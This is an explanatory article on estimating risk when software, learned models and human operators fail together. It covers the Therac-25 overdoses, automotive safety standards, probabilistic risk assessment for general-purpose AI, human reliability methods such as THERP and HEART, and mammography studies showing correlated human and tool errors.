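AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25. The machine could treat a patient directly with an electron beam, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented dangerous combinations. AECL left some of these off the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

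AECL analysed the new machine with a fault tree in March 1983. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. In their tree, the computer could fail only through faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" 4 in a billion, without justifying either number. Supporting the first figure by testing would take about 300 billion failure-free trials.

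The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. A woman having treatment after breast cancer surgery felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me," but the technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 rads in a normal treatment. When he asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, its engineers told him it could not.

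Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment. It showed an obscure error message and the words "no dose". The operator pressed P, for "proceed", and it stopped again. She did this four times before the machine shut down completely. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

Pressing P was standard procedure. The machines malfunctioned often, and until then the interruptions had not harmed patients. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the beam was regularly slightly out of tune, so the designers let operators retry up to five times. Operators had learned that the malfunction messages did not matter, and nothing on the display suggested otherwise. The fault tree included neither the software error nor the operators' habit of pressing P.

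AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton failure. It suspected a faulty switch, redesigned the mechanism and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Two more patients received overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986, and both died.

The cause at Tyler was a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of tasks running at once. As Leveson and Turner describe it, the operator had typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. Part of the software missed the correction during the about eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets. The turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays. In the first Tyler accident, the machine stopped with another obscure message, and the operator pressed P, giving the patient a second overdose.

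An operator could trigger the fault only by editing a prescription within eight seconds. Operators who had used the machine for months could work that fast, so the failure became more likely as operators gained skill. An analyst who estimated software failure and operator behaviour separately would have missed this connection.

After the accidents, AECL did a new analysis, which Leveson and Turner discuss in a sidebar, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*. This time AECL included software and assigned every kind of software error the same rate, 1 failure per 10,000 hours. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. The analysis still helped by showing where a single failure could hurt someone. A consultant who read the code could not vouch for two of its functions, and AECL added hardware interlocks that worked without the computer.

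The Therac-20 had related software problems, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries. Such protection is less common than it might seem. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### When the code is right and the answer is wrong

Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. They wrote that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody thought to cover. Learned models make this problem worse. Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so developers train a model on examples. The resulting program can fail to detect a pedestrian even when it executes every instruction correctly. Inspecting the code will not reveal the error, and there may be no single line to repair.

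The 3/n rule still holds for a learned model, since it makes no assumptions about what is inside the box. It does require the conditions of use to match those of the test, and they often change. Suppose a model misses 1 stopped vehicle in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. If 5 per cent of the test encounters are at night, the overall miss rate is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

If the owner then sells the cars to a delivery company that meets 30 per cent of its stopped vehicles at night, the rate becomes 0.0031. The unchanged model is now five times more likely to miss a vehicle. New kinds of vehicle, different road markings or an ageing camera could have a similar effect. Retraining may help, but it produces a new program that the old test results don't cover.

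Cars running the same model also share its mistakes. If the model misreads a new type of road sign, it will probably do so in every car that passes one, whereas worn brakes fail on one car at a time. The long-run accident rate may be the same, but the accidents will come close together. A fleet accumulates test hours quickly, which helps because testing requires an enormous number of them, but driving a thousand cars on the same sunny roads reveals little about how the model performs in snow.

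The car industry has a separate standard for harm that occurs when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022 on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is inadequate, as when low sun blinds a working camera. It also covers foreseeable misuse. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

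Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, then change the design or restrict where the system may operate. They classify situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known, and aim to make both the known and unknown hazardous groups acceptably small. The size of the unknown group is hard to estimate, and developers have to infer it from how often further testing turns up something new.

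ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the choice and quality of training data, model testing, the argument that the system is safe enough, and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. Like the aviation guidance, it mainly sets out what developers should do and what evidence they should gather. It does not give analysts a ready-made failure rate.

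### Adapting the older methods to a factory vehicle

In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) tried the established methods on a learned model. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, where he works, funded the research, but the views are his own. His example is a small driverless truck that carries materials around a factory and uses cameras and lidar (laser ranging) to avoid people and machines.

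For the hazard and operability study, he added guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". The team uses "misinterpretation" to consider a truck that mistakes a shiny floor for open space, and "drift" to ask what happens as the factory gradually changes. The fault tree includes problems such as biased training data, which appears in two places because it could affect more than one function.

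He also used a version of failure mode and effects analysis that scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. A vision system misreading its surroundings scored highest, at 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. These scores rank failures by priority and are not probabilities.

The layer of protection analysis does produce a rate. In one scenario the truck's navigation goes wrong because conditions have drifted, which Chambers assumes would lead to a collision once in ten years if nothing intervened. Four safeguards stand in the way:

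| Safeguard | Assumed chance of failure | Chambers's comment on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects anomalies and stops the truck | 0.1 | May fail with the main model if both had similar training data |
| Operator overrides the truck remotely | 0.1 | Depends on operator fatigue and delay |
| Separate lidar system for avoiding collisions | 0.01 | Different sensor and software reduce shared failures |
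| Emergency stop button, pressed by an operator | 0.1 | Hardware does not depend on the AI |

Multiplying all the figures together gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000 years. But two of the four safeguards need an operator to notice the danger, and both fail if the same person is responsible for them and is looking elsewhere. Counting them as one safeguard raises the estimate to one in 100,000 years, which just meets the target. If the anomaly detector also shares the main model's blind spot, the estimate rises to one in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target.

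Chambers warns that analysts cannot assume the layers are independent when AI is involved, yet his worksheet multiplies their failure probabilities as if they were. The operator's figure also stays at 0.1 however rarely the truck has needed help, just as the handover figure for the ship's bridge is fixed. He presents the method as a first step for simple systems and doubts that periodic reviews will catch risks that change over time.

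### Probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI

An analyst can list most of the ways a factory truck might do its job badly, because it has only one job. This is harder for a general-purpose model, which can write code, give medical advice and operate other software. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a method for such systems in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They argue that engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid, so their method starts with what the model can do and works forward to possible harm. It covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

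The assessors go through a list of the system's characteristics, including its capabilities, specialist knowledge and access to the outside world. For each one, they ask what harm could follow if it were as strong as it plausibly could be. They consider harm from a system that is good at something dangerous and from one that makes mistakes, then write a scenario that traces each step from the model to the damage.

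They place the outcome in one of six severity levels. The lowest starts at one death or 10 million dollars of damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths. To estimate likelihood, they break the scenario into steps and give each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. One simplified example is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

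An accident would need different steps, such as the model making an error and its user failing to catch it. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to allow for dependence between steps. They also list failure rates for human oversight among the evidence to use, but assessors have to find those rates elsewhere.

The assessors then choose a likelihood band. Most bands span a factor of ten, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 over the period of the assessment. A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. When several people take part, they make separate estimates, compare their reasoning where they disagree, and keep the highest estimate that remains. The final report also shows the highest risk level for each group of characteristics.

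Keeping the highest value prevents a serious danger from being hidden by an average, but the score doesn't reflect how many dangerous scenarios there are. A system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same overall score as a system with fifty such scenarios, even though the second is more likely to cause harm. The score can help developers decide what to fix first, but it cannot replace an accident rate.

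The numbers rest largely on the assessors' judgement. If testers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, that is partial evidence for the probability of one step, but the assessors still have to decide how closely the test resembles real use. Uncertainty also grows with each step. If three steps each have a probability somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, their product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

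Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may arrive at different risk levels, and that estimates for events that have never happened are hard to check. They see the method's main benefit as making assessors write down their assumptions so that others can challenge them. When they published the method, the spreadsheet that implements it was an early version in its first user tests.

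## Estimating how often operators err

A fault tree or event tree that includes a person needs a probability that the person will fail. Engineers and psychologists estimate this probability with human reliability analysis, a group of methods developed mostly in the nuclear industry. The result, called a human error probability, is the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion.

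*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that human failure is responsible for 50 to 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry. Accident statistics alone cannot give the probability of an error, because calculating it also requires a count of the times people did the task correctly, and hardly anyone records those.

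### From a task to a probability

Most of the methods follow the same five steps. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) shows how the steps fit together, using the example of a technician who takes a nuclear plant's backup diesel generator off line every Monday, tests it and puts it back on line.

1. **Break the task down.** The analyst lists each action, using written procedures, interviews and observation of people at work.
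2. **Find the possible errors.** The technician could forget to put the generator back on line (an error of omission) or turn the wrong switch (an error of commission).
3. **Assign a probability.** Swain and Guttmann assume a 0.01 chance that the technician forgets.
4. **Adjust for conditions.** Performance shaping factors, such as time pressure, poor labels or lack of training, raise or lower the probability. This example needs no adjustment.
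5. **Allow for recovery.** An inspector checks the generator straight afterwards and has a 0.1 chance of overlooking the mistake. The chance that the error survives is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

If both people fail, the generator stays off line until the next Monday, so on average it is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time. A second check four days after the test, with a 5 per cent chance of missing the problem, would reduce this to about 0.06 per cent.

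### THERP and the value of a second pair of eyes

Swain and Guttmann developed the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP) at Sandia, an American government laboratory, and published the final edition of its handbook in 1983. The analyst draws an event tree of the task, looks up the error probabilities in the handbook's tables, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Swain and Guttmann's general estimate of the probability of leaving out a step or doing it wrongly is 0.003.

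They took some figures from laboratory experiments and from industrial and military records. They estimated the rest themselves and wrote, "we hope that others will verify our speculations".

Their figures for people who check other people's work are the closest match to a driver who supervises a car. A checker with a written checklist misses an error 10 per cent of the time, and one without a checklist misses it 20 per cent of the time. For an unusual, one-off check, the rate falls to 5 per cent because the checker is more alert. In the factory studies behind these estimates, inspectors found between 30 and 90 per cent of defects. They tended to do worst when defects were rare and the inspection was passive, conditions that also apply to a driver whose car seldom makes a mistake.

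Inspectors may also not carry out a check as the procedure describes it. At one assembly plant, the inspector was supposed to look up how tightly a part should be fastened, then watch the meter while the assembler tightened it. Swain and Guttmann describe an inspector who instead asked the assembler for the correct value. The assembler then watched the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that the inspector followed the procedure would have underestimated the chance of an error by a factor of ten.

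### Five levels of dependence

THERP's most lasting contribution is a way to adjust the probability of one failure when another has already happened. Swain and Guttmann show why this is needed with the example of a technician calibrating three instruments. If he has a 0.01 chance of getting each one wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that he gets all three wrong is 1 in a million. But he may have set up his test equipment incorrectly, which would throw off all three. They put the probability of all three errors at 1 in 1,000, allowing for the chance that he becomes suspicious partway through.

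When no data exist for such a case, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula that uses N, the probability of the second failure if nothing has gone wrong beforehand. The table applies the formulas to the driver who meets a stopped vehicle, with N set to 0.01. As before, the system fails to brake in 1 of 100 encounters.

| Level of dependence | Formula | Chance that the driver fails, once the system has failed | Chance of a collision per encounter |
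|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The choice of level therefore changes the estimate by up to a factor of 100. Even low dependence makes a collision six times as likely as zero dependence. In the earlier example, where darkness affected both the camera and the driver, the driver failed in 3.25 per cent of the encounters in which the system had failed. This rate falls between two levels of the scale, zero and low dependence.

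At the higher levels of dependence, the driver's basic error probability, N, has little effect on the number of collisions. Halving N from 0.01 to 0.005 halves the number of collisions under zero dependence, but reduces it by only half a per cent under high dependence. Choosing the wrong level can therefore cancel the benefit of refining N.

Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or space, serve the same function, or involve people with similar training and status. When in doubt, they advise choosing the higher level. These guidelines mainly concern pairs of human actions. Swain and Guttmann accept that a person's reaction can also depend on what the equipment has done, but they assume zero dependence between equipment failures and human failures in their worked example of three valves.

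Each formula moves N towards certainty by a fraction of the distance, which is 5 per cent for low dependence, about 14 per cent for moderate and 50 per cent for high. Swain and Guttmann chose these values because the answers looked believable. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made double failures seem too rare, and evenly spaced levels because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. They called their choice interim.

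Analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades, as Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. They tried to estimate the values from the errors of students who started up a simulated reactor. If the first action failed in w trials, and both actions failed in m of those, then the distance towards certainty is:

(m/w − N)/(1 − N)

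In one pair of actions, the first failed in five trials, and the second also failed in one of those five. With N at 0.001, the result is about 20 per cent. The results for the eight pairs Yang and Park list range from 20 to 100 per cent, well above THERP's low and moderate levels. But each estimate rests on only one or two double failures, and Yang and Park present the results as preliminary. They used students because professional operators made too few errors on the simplified simulator.

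### HEART

J. C. Williams developed the human error assessment and reduction technique, or HEART, in Britain in the mid-1980s. It is quicker than THERP because the analyst does not have to draw a tree. The analyst matches the whole task to one of a few general types, each with a basic error probability, then multiplies by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. The factor is:

(maximum effect − 1) × proportion that applies + 1

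In one standard example, an inexperienced plant operator has to isolate a bypass route. He usually does it the wrong way and does not know the danger, and there are rumours that the plant will close. The basic error probability for this type of task is 0.003.

| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion that applies | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Need to use an opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
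| Misjudged risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The error probability is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4 × 2.2 × 1.12, or about 0.27. The conditions make the error about 90 times more likely. The proportions are the analyst's judgement, so a more optimistic analyst could get a much lower answer. Multiplying also treats the conditions as independent, although inexperience may be why the operator misjudges the risk.

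### SPAR-H, ATHEANA and IDHEAS

SPAR-H, published in 2005, was developed to give the NRC a quick way to judge how serious a plant's equipment failures and operating errors had been. It separates diagnosis, which includes deciding what to do, from action, and assigns a basic error probability of 0.01 to diagnosis and 0.001 to action. The analyst multiplies each probability by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst then adds the two results to get the total error probability.

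Multiplication can produce a probability above 1. If the conditions make a diagnosis error 200 times more likely, 0.01 becomes 2. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, gives a correction for such cases:

(basic probability × combined factor) / (basic probability × (combined factor − 1) + 1)

Here the corrected answer is 2/2.99, or 0.67. The handbook recommends a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for any single human failure, and analysts need a documented reason to go lower. Ample time alone does not justify a tiny probability, because the operators at Three Mile Island had hours and still made mistakes.

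ATHEANA, which the NRC published in 2000, changed the starting point. Instead of beginning with a routine task and adjusting for conditions, the analyst looks for situations that would make a wrong action seem right. This makes it better suited to errors of commission, such as the decision to cut back emergency cooling at Three Mile Island. The calculation has three parts:

P(human failure) = P(misleading situation) × P(unsafe action in that situation) × P(no recovery)

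Suppose low sun makes a stopped vehicle look like a shadow while the dashboard shows an empty lane in 5 per cent of encounters. If half of the drivers then fail to brake, and four fifths of those do not correct their mistake in time, the probability of all three events is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.02. These figures are invented, and in a real analysis most would come from expert judgement.

The NRC's newest method is IDHEAS, whose version for analysing plant events dates from 2022. It divides an operator's work into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. For each critical task, the analyst identifies which of these could fail and which conditions affect it. A separate calculation covers the chance that the operator does everything correctly but runs out of time. The two combine as follows:

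P(error) = 1 − (1 − P(mental or physical failure)) × (1 − P(too little time))

In the stopped-vehicle example, a 0.008 chance that the driver is not looking and a 0.002 chance that she reacts too late give a total of 0.009984.

IDHEAS also handles dependence differently from THERP. Following NRC guidance, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second, then recalculates the probability of the second under those circumstances. For a driver, this could mean asking what the dashboard shows when the system has missed a vehicle. But the guidance covers one human failure followed by another, so applying it to a failure of the car's software would extend the method.

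### Where a lapse in monitoring fits

An analyst can enter a lapse in monitoring into any of these methods, but none has a factor for how reliable the automation has been, even though complacency depends on it. In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) observes that researchers usually study human error separately from AI failures. Wen applies the term "AI" to industrial control systems in general.

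In THERP, a method for predicting human error rates, Swain and Guttmann assume that a control room operator checks the panels most carefully at the start of a shift and becomes less likely to notice an abnormal reading with each hourly scan. They recognised that an operator who has seen four normal readings expects a fifth, like an inspector on a production line that rarely makes a bad part. But a reading that has just changed may also attract attention. They did not know how to quantify either effect, so they assumed that the two cancelled out.

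They also noted that success at one task can cause overconfidence at the next, but left this effect out because they thought it was relatively rare in nuclear plants. The final edition doubles error probabilities when an operator has very little to do. This doubling could apply to the driver of a partly automated car, but it is the same whether the car makes a mistake every day or once a year.

For prolonged inactivity or repetitive, undemanding work, HEART multiplies the error probability by 1.1 for the first half-hour and by 1.05 for each hour after that. Two and a half hours of quiet motorway driving would raise the probability by only about a fifth. HEART's lowest basic error probability, 0.00002, is for responding to a command with the help of an automated system that correctly interprets the situation. HEART has no matching task type for an automated system that is wrong.

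In SPAR-H, an analyst would probably have to enter inattention under fitness for duty or work processes. In ATHEANA, the analyst can include months of faultless braking in the misleading situation, but still has to estimate how many drivers would have stopped watching. In IDHEAS, the analyst can treat the lapse as a failure of detection. Its 20 performance-influencing factors, as listed by Wen, include mental fatigue and distraction but not trust in automation.

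Complacency and automation bias also belong in different parts of THERP's formulas. Complacency raises N, because a driver who has stopped watching is more likely to miss any stopped vehicle, whether or not the system detects it. Automation bias creates dependence, because the system's failure causes the driver's when the driver believes a display that wrongly shows an empty lane. If complacency raises N to 0.05 and the display creates low dependence, the driver fails in 9.75 per cent of the encounters in which the system has failed, and the collision probability is about 1 in 1,000. An analyst could get the same total by choosing a higher level of dependence, but would not learn from it whether to work on the driver's attention or the display.

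### Relying on the driver without estimating error

Car makers rarely use these methods to judge whether a driver can cope with a fault. Instead, they follow ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, and sort each hazardous situation into a controllability class.

| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
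| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99 per cent |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90 per cent |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90 per cent |

Engineers combine this class with the severity of the possible injury and how often the situation occurs. The result is a safety integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorously they must develop the system. For a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D, the strictest.

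The choice of dependence level could therefore change the engineering requirements. If 1 per cent of drivers fail to avoid the stopped vehicle, the situation is C1. Low dependence raises the failure rate to about 6 per cent, which makes the situation C2, and moderate dependence raises it to about 15 per cent, which makes the situation C3.

To support a C2 rating, the standard suggests a test with 20 drivers. If all of them avoid harm, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at least about 85 per cent of drivers would. This follows from the 3/n rule, which gives a failure rate of up to 3/20, or 15 per cent. The definition of C2 requires 90 per cent, but the standard accepts this result as adequate evidence. By the same rule, supporting C1 would take about 300 drivers without a failure, which the standard acknowledges may not be practical.

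Under ISO 26262, engineers also assume that the driver is fit to drive, has a licence and obeys the law, including the duty to take care. Those assumptions are reasonable for a steering fault in an ordinary car. For partial driving automation, they exclude the problem of complacency, since a complacent driver is by definition not watching as the law requires. A test in which drivers know that researchers are observing them has a similar weakness, because they may pay more attention than usual.

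Other industries also rely on fixed assumptions about people. For layer of protection analysis, Wen gives typical failure probabilities of 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm and 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress. Aircraft makers may assume that pilots will recognise certain failures and respond correctly. Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents examined this assumption.

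Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. It gives no method for measuring the bias and no limit on how much is acceptable. A maker could meet part of the requirement with a warning in the manual, although the experimental research reviewed earlier found that instructions did not prevent the bias.

As adopted in 2024, the article adds a stronger safeguard for most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each missed 10 per cent of false matches and they worked independently, 1 per cent of false matches would get past both. Swain and Guttmann would assume high dependence between successive checkers and give the second a failure probability of about 0.5 when the first had failed,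 so about 5 per cent would get past both.

### Methods built for autonomous systems

In 2020, Marilia Ramos, Christoph Thieme, Ingrid Utne and Ali Mosleh described Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA), a method they developed for systems in which people and software share the work. They applied it to a ship that navigates itself while operators on shore supervise.

The analyst first draws a diagram of how an accident could unfold, for example when the autonomous ship meets another vessel on a collision course. The next step is concurrent task analysis, in which the analyst lists the tasks of the ship and of the shore operators side by side and divides each into gathering information, deciding and acting. Links between the lists show where one side needs something from the other. For example, the operators cannot decide whether to take over until the ship has sent its position and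 an accurate picture of the traffic. Finally, the analyst uses fault trees to trace how a failure on one side could spread to the other.

This can reveal failures that a separate analysis of the operator would miss, such as alert, well-trained operators failing to intervene because the ship's system never notified them of a fishing boat. In THERP, an analyst might record this as a human error and recommend more training, which would not help.

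Camila Correa-Jullian, Ramos, Mosleh and Jiaqi Ma extended the approach to driverless fleets in 2024. They studied Level 4 cars with no safety driver, supervised by remote operators, and combined concurrent task analysis with fault trees and a control-based hazard analysis. They also analyzed the company running the fleet and highlighted its role in preventing incidents. For example, the company decides how many cars each operator supervises, which affects whether anyone is free when several cars need help at once.

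Concurrent task analysis shows where the operator depends on the machine for information, but it does not give the probability that the operator has stopped paying attention. An analyst who adds "operator is not monitoring" to the fault tree has to get that probability from another source.

Some researchers are trying to rely less on expert judgement by recording what operators do. In *InSight-R*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) used software to log operators' mouse movements, clicks and timing in a simulated nuclear control room, and matched the logs to a map of the buttons and displays on each screen. The system flags sequences in which operators often made errors or took unusually long, then links them to steps in the written procedures. Analysts can examine those steps as points where operators might fail, instead of relying only on experts to choose them.

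The system also measures features of the screen that could cause mistakes. One measure uses a language model to find labels with similar meanings, such as "Main Pump Start" and "Main Pump Shutdown". Such measurements are easier to repeat than an expert's opinion of whether a display is confusing. But click logs are much less informative about operators whose job is to watch, because they may go for hours without touching anything whether or not they are paying attention.

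## Models of the machine and the operator failing together

In the earlier example of the stopped vehicle, darkness more than tripled the estimated collision probability because it made both the system and the driver more likely to fail. In the 1980s, reliability engineers worked out a general formula for the size of this effect in any mix of situations. They derived it for computer programs and later applied it to the people who use them.

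### The product of the averages plus the covariance

Suppose an analyst sorts a car's encounters with stopped vehicles into situations, such as a clear day or an unlit road in the rain. Situation x accounts for a share p(x) of the encounters. In that situation the system fails with probability m(x) and the driver with probability h(x). Suppose also that the two failures are independent within any one situation. The chance that both fail in an encounter is then:

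P(both fail) = Σ p(x) m(x) h(x)

Let M and H be the average failure probabilities of the system and the driver. Their covariance measures how far the two tend to be high in the same situations:

cov(m, h) = Σ p(x) [m(x) − M] [h(x) − H]

Multiplying out the brackets gives Σ p(x) m(x) h(x) − MH, so:

P(both fail) = MH + cov(m, h)

The covariance is zero if either the system or the driver is equally reliable in every situation. It is positive if both tend to fail in the same situations, and negative if one tends to be more reliable where the other is less reliable.

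The following example uses invented numbers.

| Situation | Share of encounters | System fails | Driver fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.007462 |
| Average | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000748 |

The product of the averages is 0.0001 and the covariance is 0.000648. Adding them gives a collision in about 1 in 1,300 encounters, whereas the product alone would give 1 in 10,000. More than 99 per cent of the collisions happen in hard situations.

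When the system has failed, this driver fails 7.5 per cent of the time, even though the driver has not reacted to the system. That is slightly more often than THERP's "low dependence" would give.

### Complacency comes on top

If months of smooth braking make the driver five times as likely to miss a stopped vehicle in both kinds of encounter, the driver's failure probability rises to 0.01 in easy encounters and 0.41 in hard ones, an average of 0.05.

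| Chance that both fail | Multiplying the averages | Allowing for shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 0.0001 | about 0.00075 |
| Complacent driver | 0.0005 | about 0.0037 |

Shared difficulty multiplies the risk by about 7.5 and complacency by another 5, so together they multiply it by about 37. An analyst who accounted for only one of them would still underestimate the risk by a factor of at least 5.

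They also need different remedies. A radar that works in the dark reduces the covariance, even if it is no better than the camera on average, but it does not make the driver more attentive. A system that monitors the driver's eyes may do that, though a dark vehicle would still be just as hard to see.

Researchers can measure shared difficulty by having people drive without the system and checking whether they struggle in the situations where the system fails. To measure changed behaviour, they have to compare how people drive in the same situations with and without the system.

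### From programs to people

The formula grew out of work on whether separately written programs can protect against each other's faults. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program for the same task. They defined the difficulty of an input as the share of those programs that fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a given input is the square of that input's difficulty. Averaged over all inputs, this chance is the square of the mean difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty.

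This variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so programs from such a population will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers work separately. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under conditions that vary. Suppose each coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60 per cent chance under another, and the conditions are equally common. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if the tosses were independent.

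The discrepancy grows when a design relies on several programs. In one hypothetical population, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five such programs that vote on the answer fail about 100 times less often than one, but would fail more than 100,000 times less often if their failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, where 5 would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty really varies, so these figures only illustrate how large the error could be.

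Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods. Their model replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the difficulties the two teams face. This covariance can be negative, because an input that is hard for one team may be easy for the other. If it is negative, the two teams' programs would in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

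A person and a camera differ more than any two teams of programmers, so it is reasonable to hope that their errors will differ too. Researchers have to measure whether they do, and some of the most detailed measurements come from breast cancer screening.

### A reader and a computer look for cancer

In breast screening, a specialist called a reader examines X-ray images and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. A computer-aided detection tool marks places on the images that deserve a closer look, but the reader makes the diagnosis. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models the reader and the tool as two parts of one system.

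In their first model, the reader follows the intended procedure of studying the images alone and then looking at the tool's marks, so a suspicious feature goes unnoticed only if both miss it. The chance of that is the product of their average probabilities of missing it, plus the covariance between those probabilities. The reader must then judge the feature correctly without help. Strigini and colleagues doubted that this was realistic, because readers might judge a feature differently depending on whether the tool had marked it. It is also hard to observe where noticing ends and judging begins.

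Their second model allows the tool to influence the reader in any way. For each class of cancers:

P(reader misses) = P(reader misses when tool is right) + P(tool is wrong) × t

Here t is how much likelier the reader is to miss a cancer when the tool is wrong than when it is right. They illustrated the model with invented figures of a realistic size:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
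| Share of cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when tool is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when tool is wrong | 18% | 90% |

With these figures, the reader misses 18.9 per cent of cancers. Making the tool ten times less likely to miss easy cancers reduces this only to 18.7 per cent. The same improvement on difficult cancers, although they are much rarer, reduces it to 17.1 per cent, because the tool's errors on them affect the reader more. With a perfect tool, the reader would still miss 16.6 per cent.

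These calculations treat t as the tool's effect on the reader, which may be wrong. Suppose the "difficult" class contains both fairly visible and nearly invisible cancers. The tool and the reader will both tend to detect the visible ones and miss the others, so t will be large even if the reader ignores the tool. To separate the tool's influence from the difficulty of the cases, researchers need to know how readers perform without the tool.

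### What the mammography data showed

In a British trial, fifty readers examined images from 180 patients, 60 of whom had cancer, once with a commercial detection tool and once without. The trial found that the tool had no significant effect on how many cancers they caught. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out why.

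Without the tool, readers missed 14 per cent of the cancers that it marked correctly and 57 per cent of those that it missed. They could not see its output, so it cannot have influenced them. The same cancers were hard for both. The tool missed a quarter of the cancers and the readers missed 24.7 per cent. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the cancer in about 6.2 per cent of readings, but both missed it in 14.3 per cent.

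Readers using the tool missed 24.2 per cent of the cancers, hardly fewer than without it. They would have missed only that 14.3 per cent if they had acted on every correct mark and otherwise performed as before. Instead, they overlooked or dismissed 12 per cent of the cancers it had marked correctly. Between readings without and with the tool, 220 decisions changed from wrong to right and 202 from right to wrong. Experts often change their minds when they see the same images twice, so many of these changes may be due to chance. But changes for the worse made up a larger share when the tool was wrong, and the difference was statistically significant.

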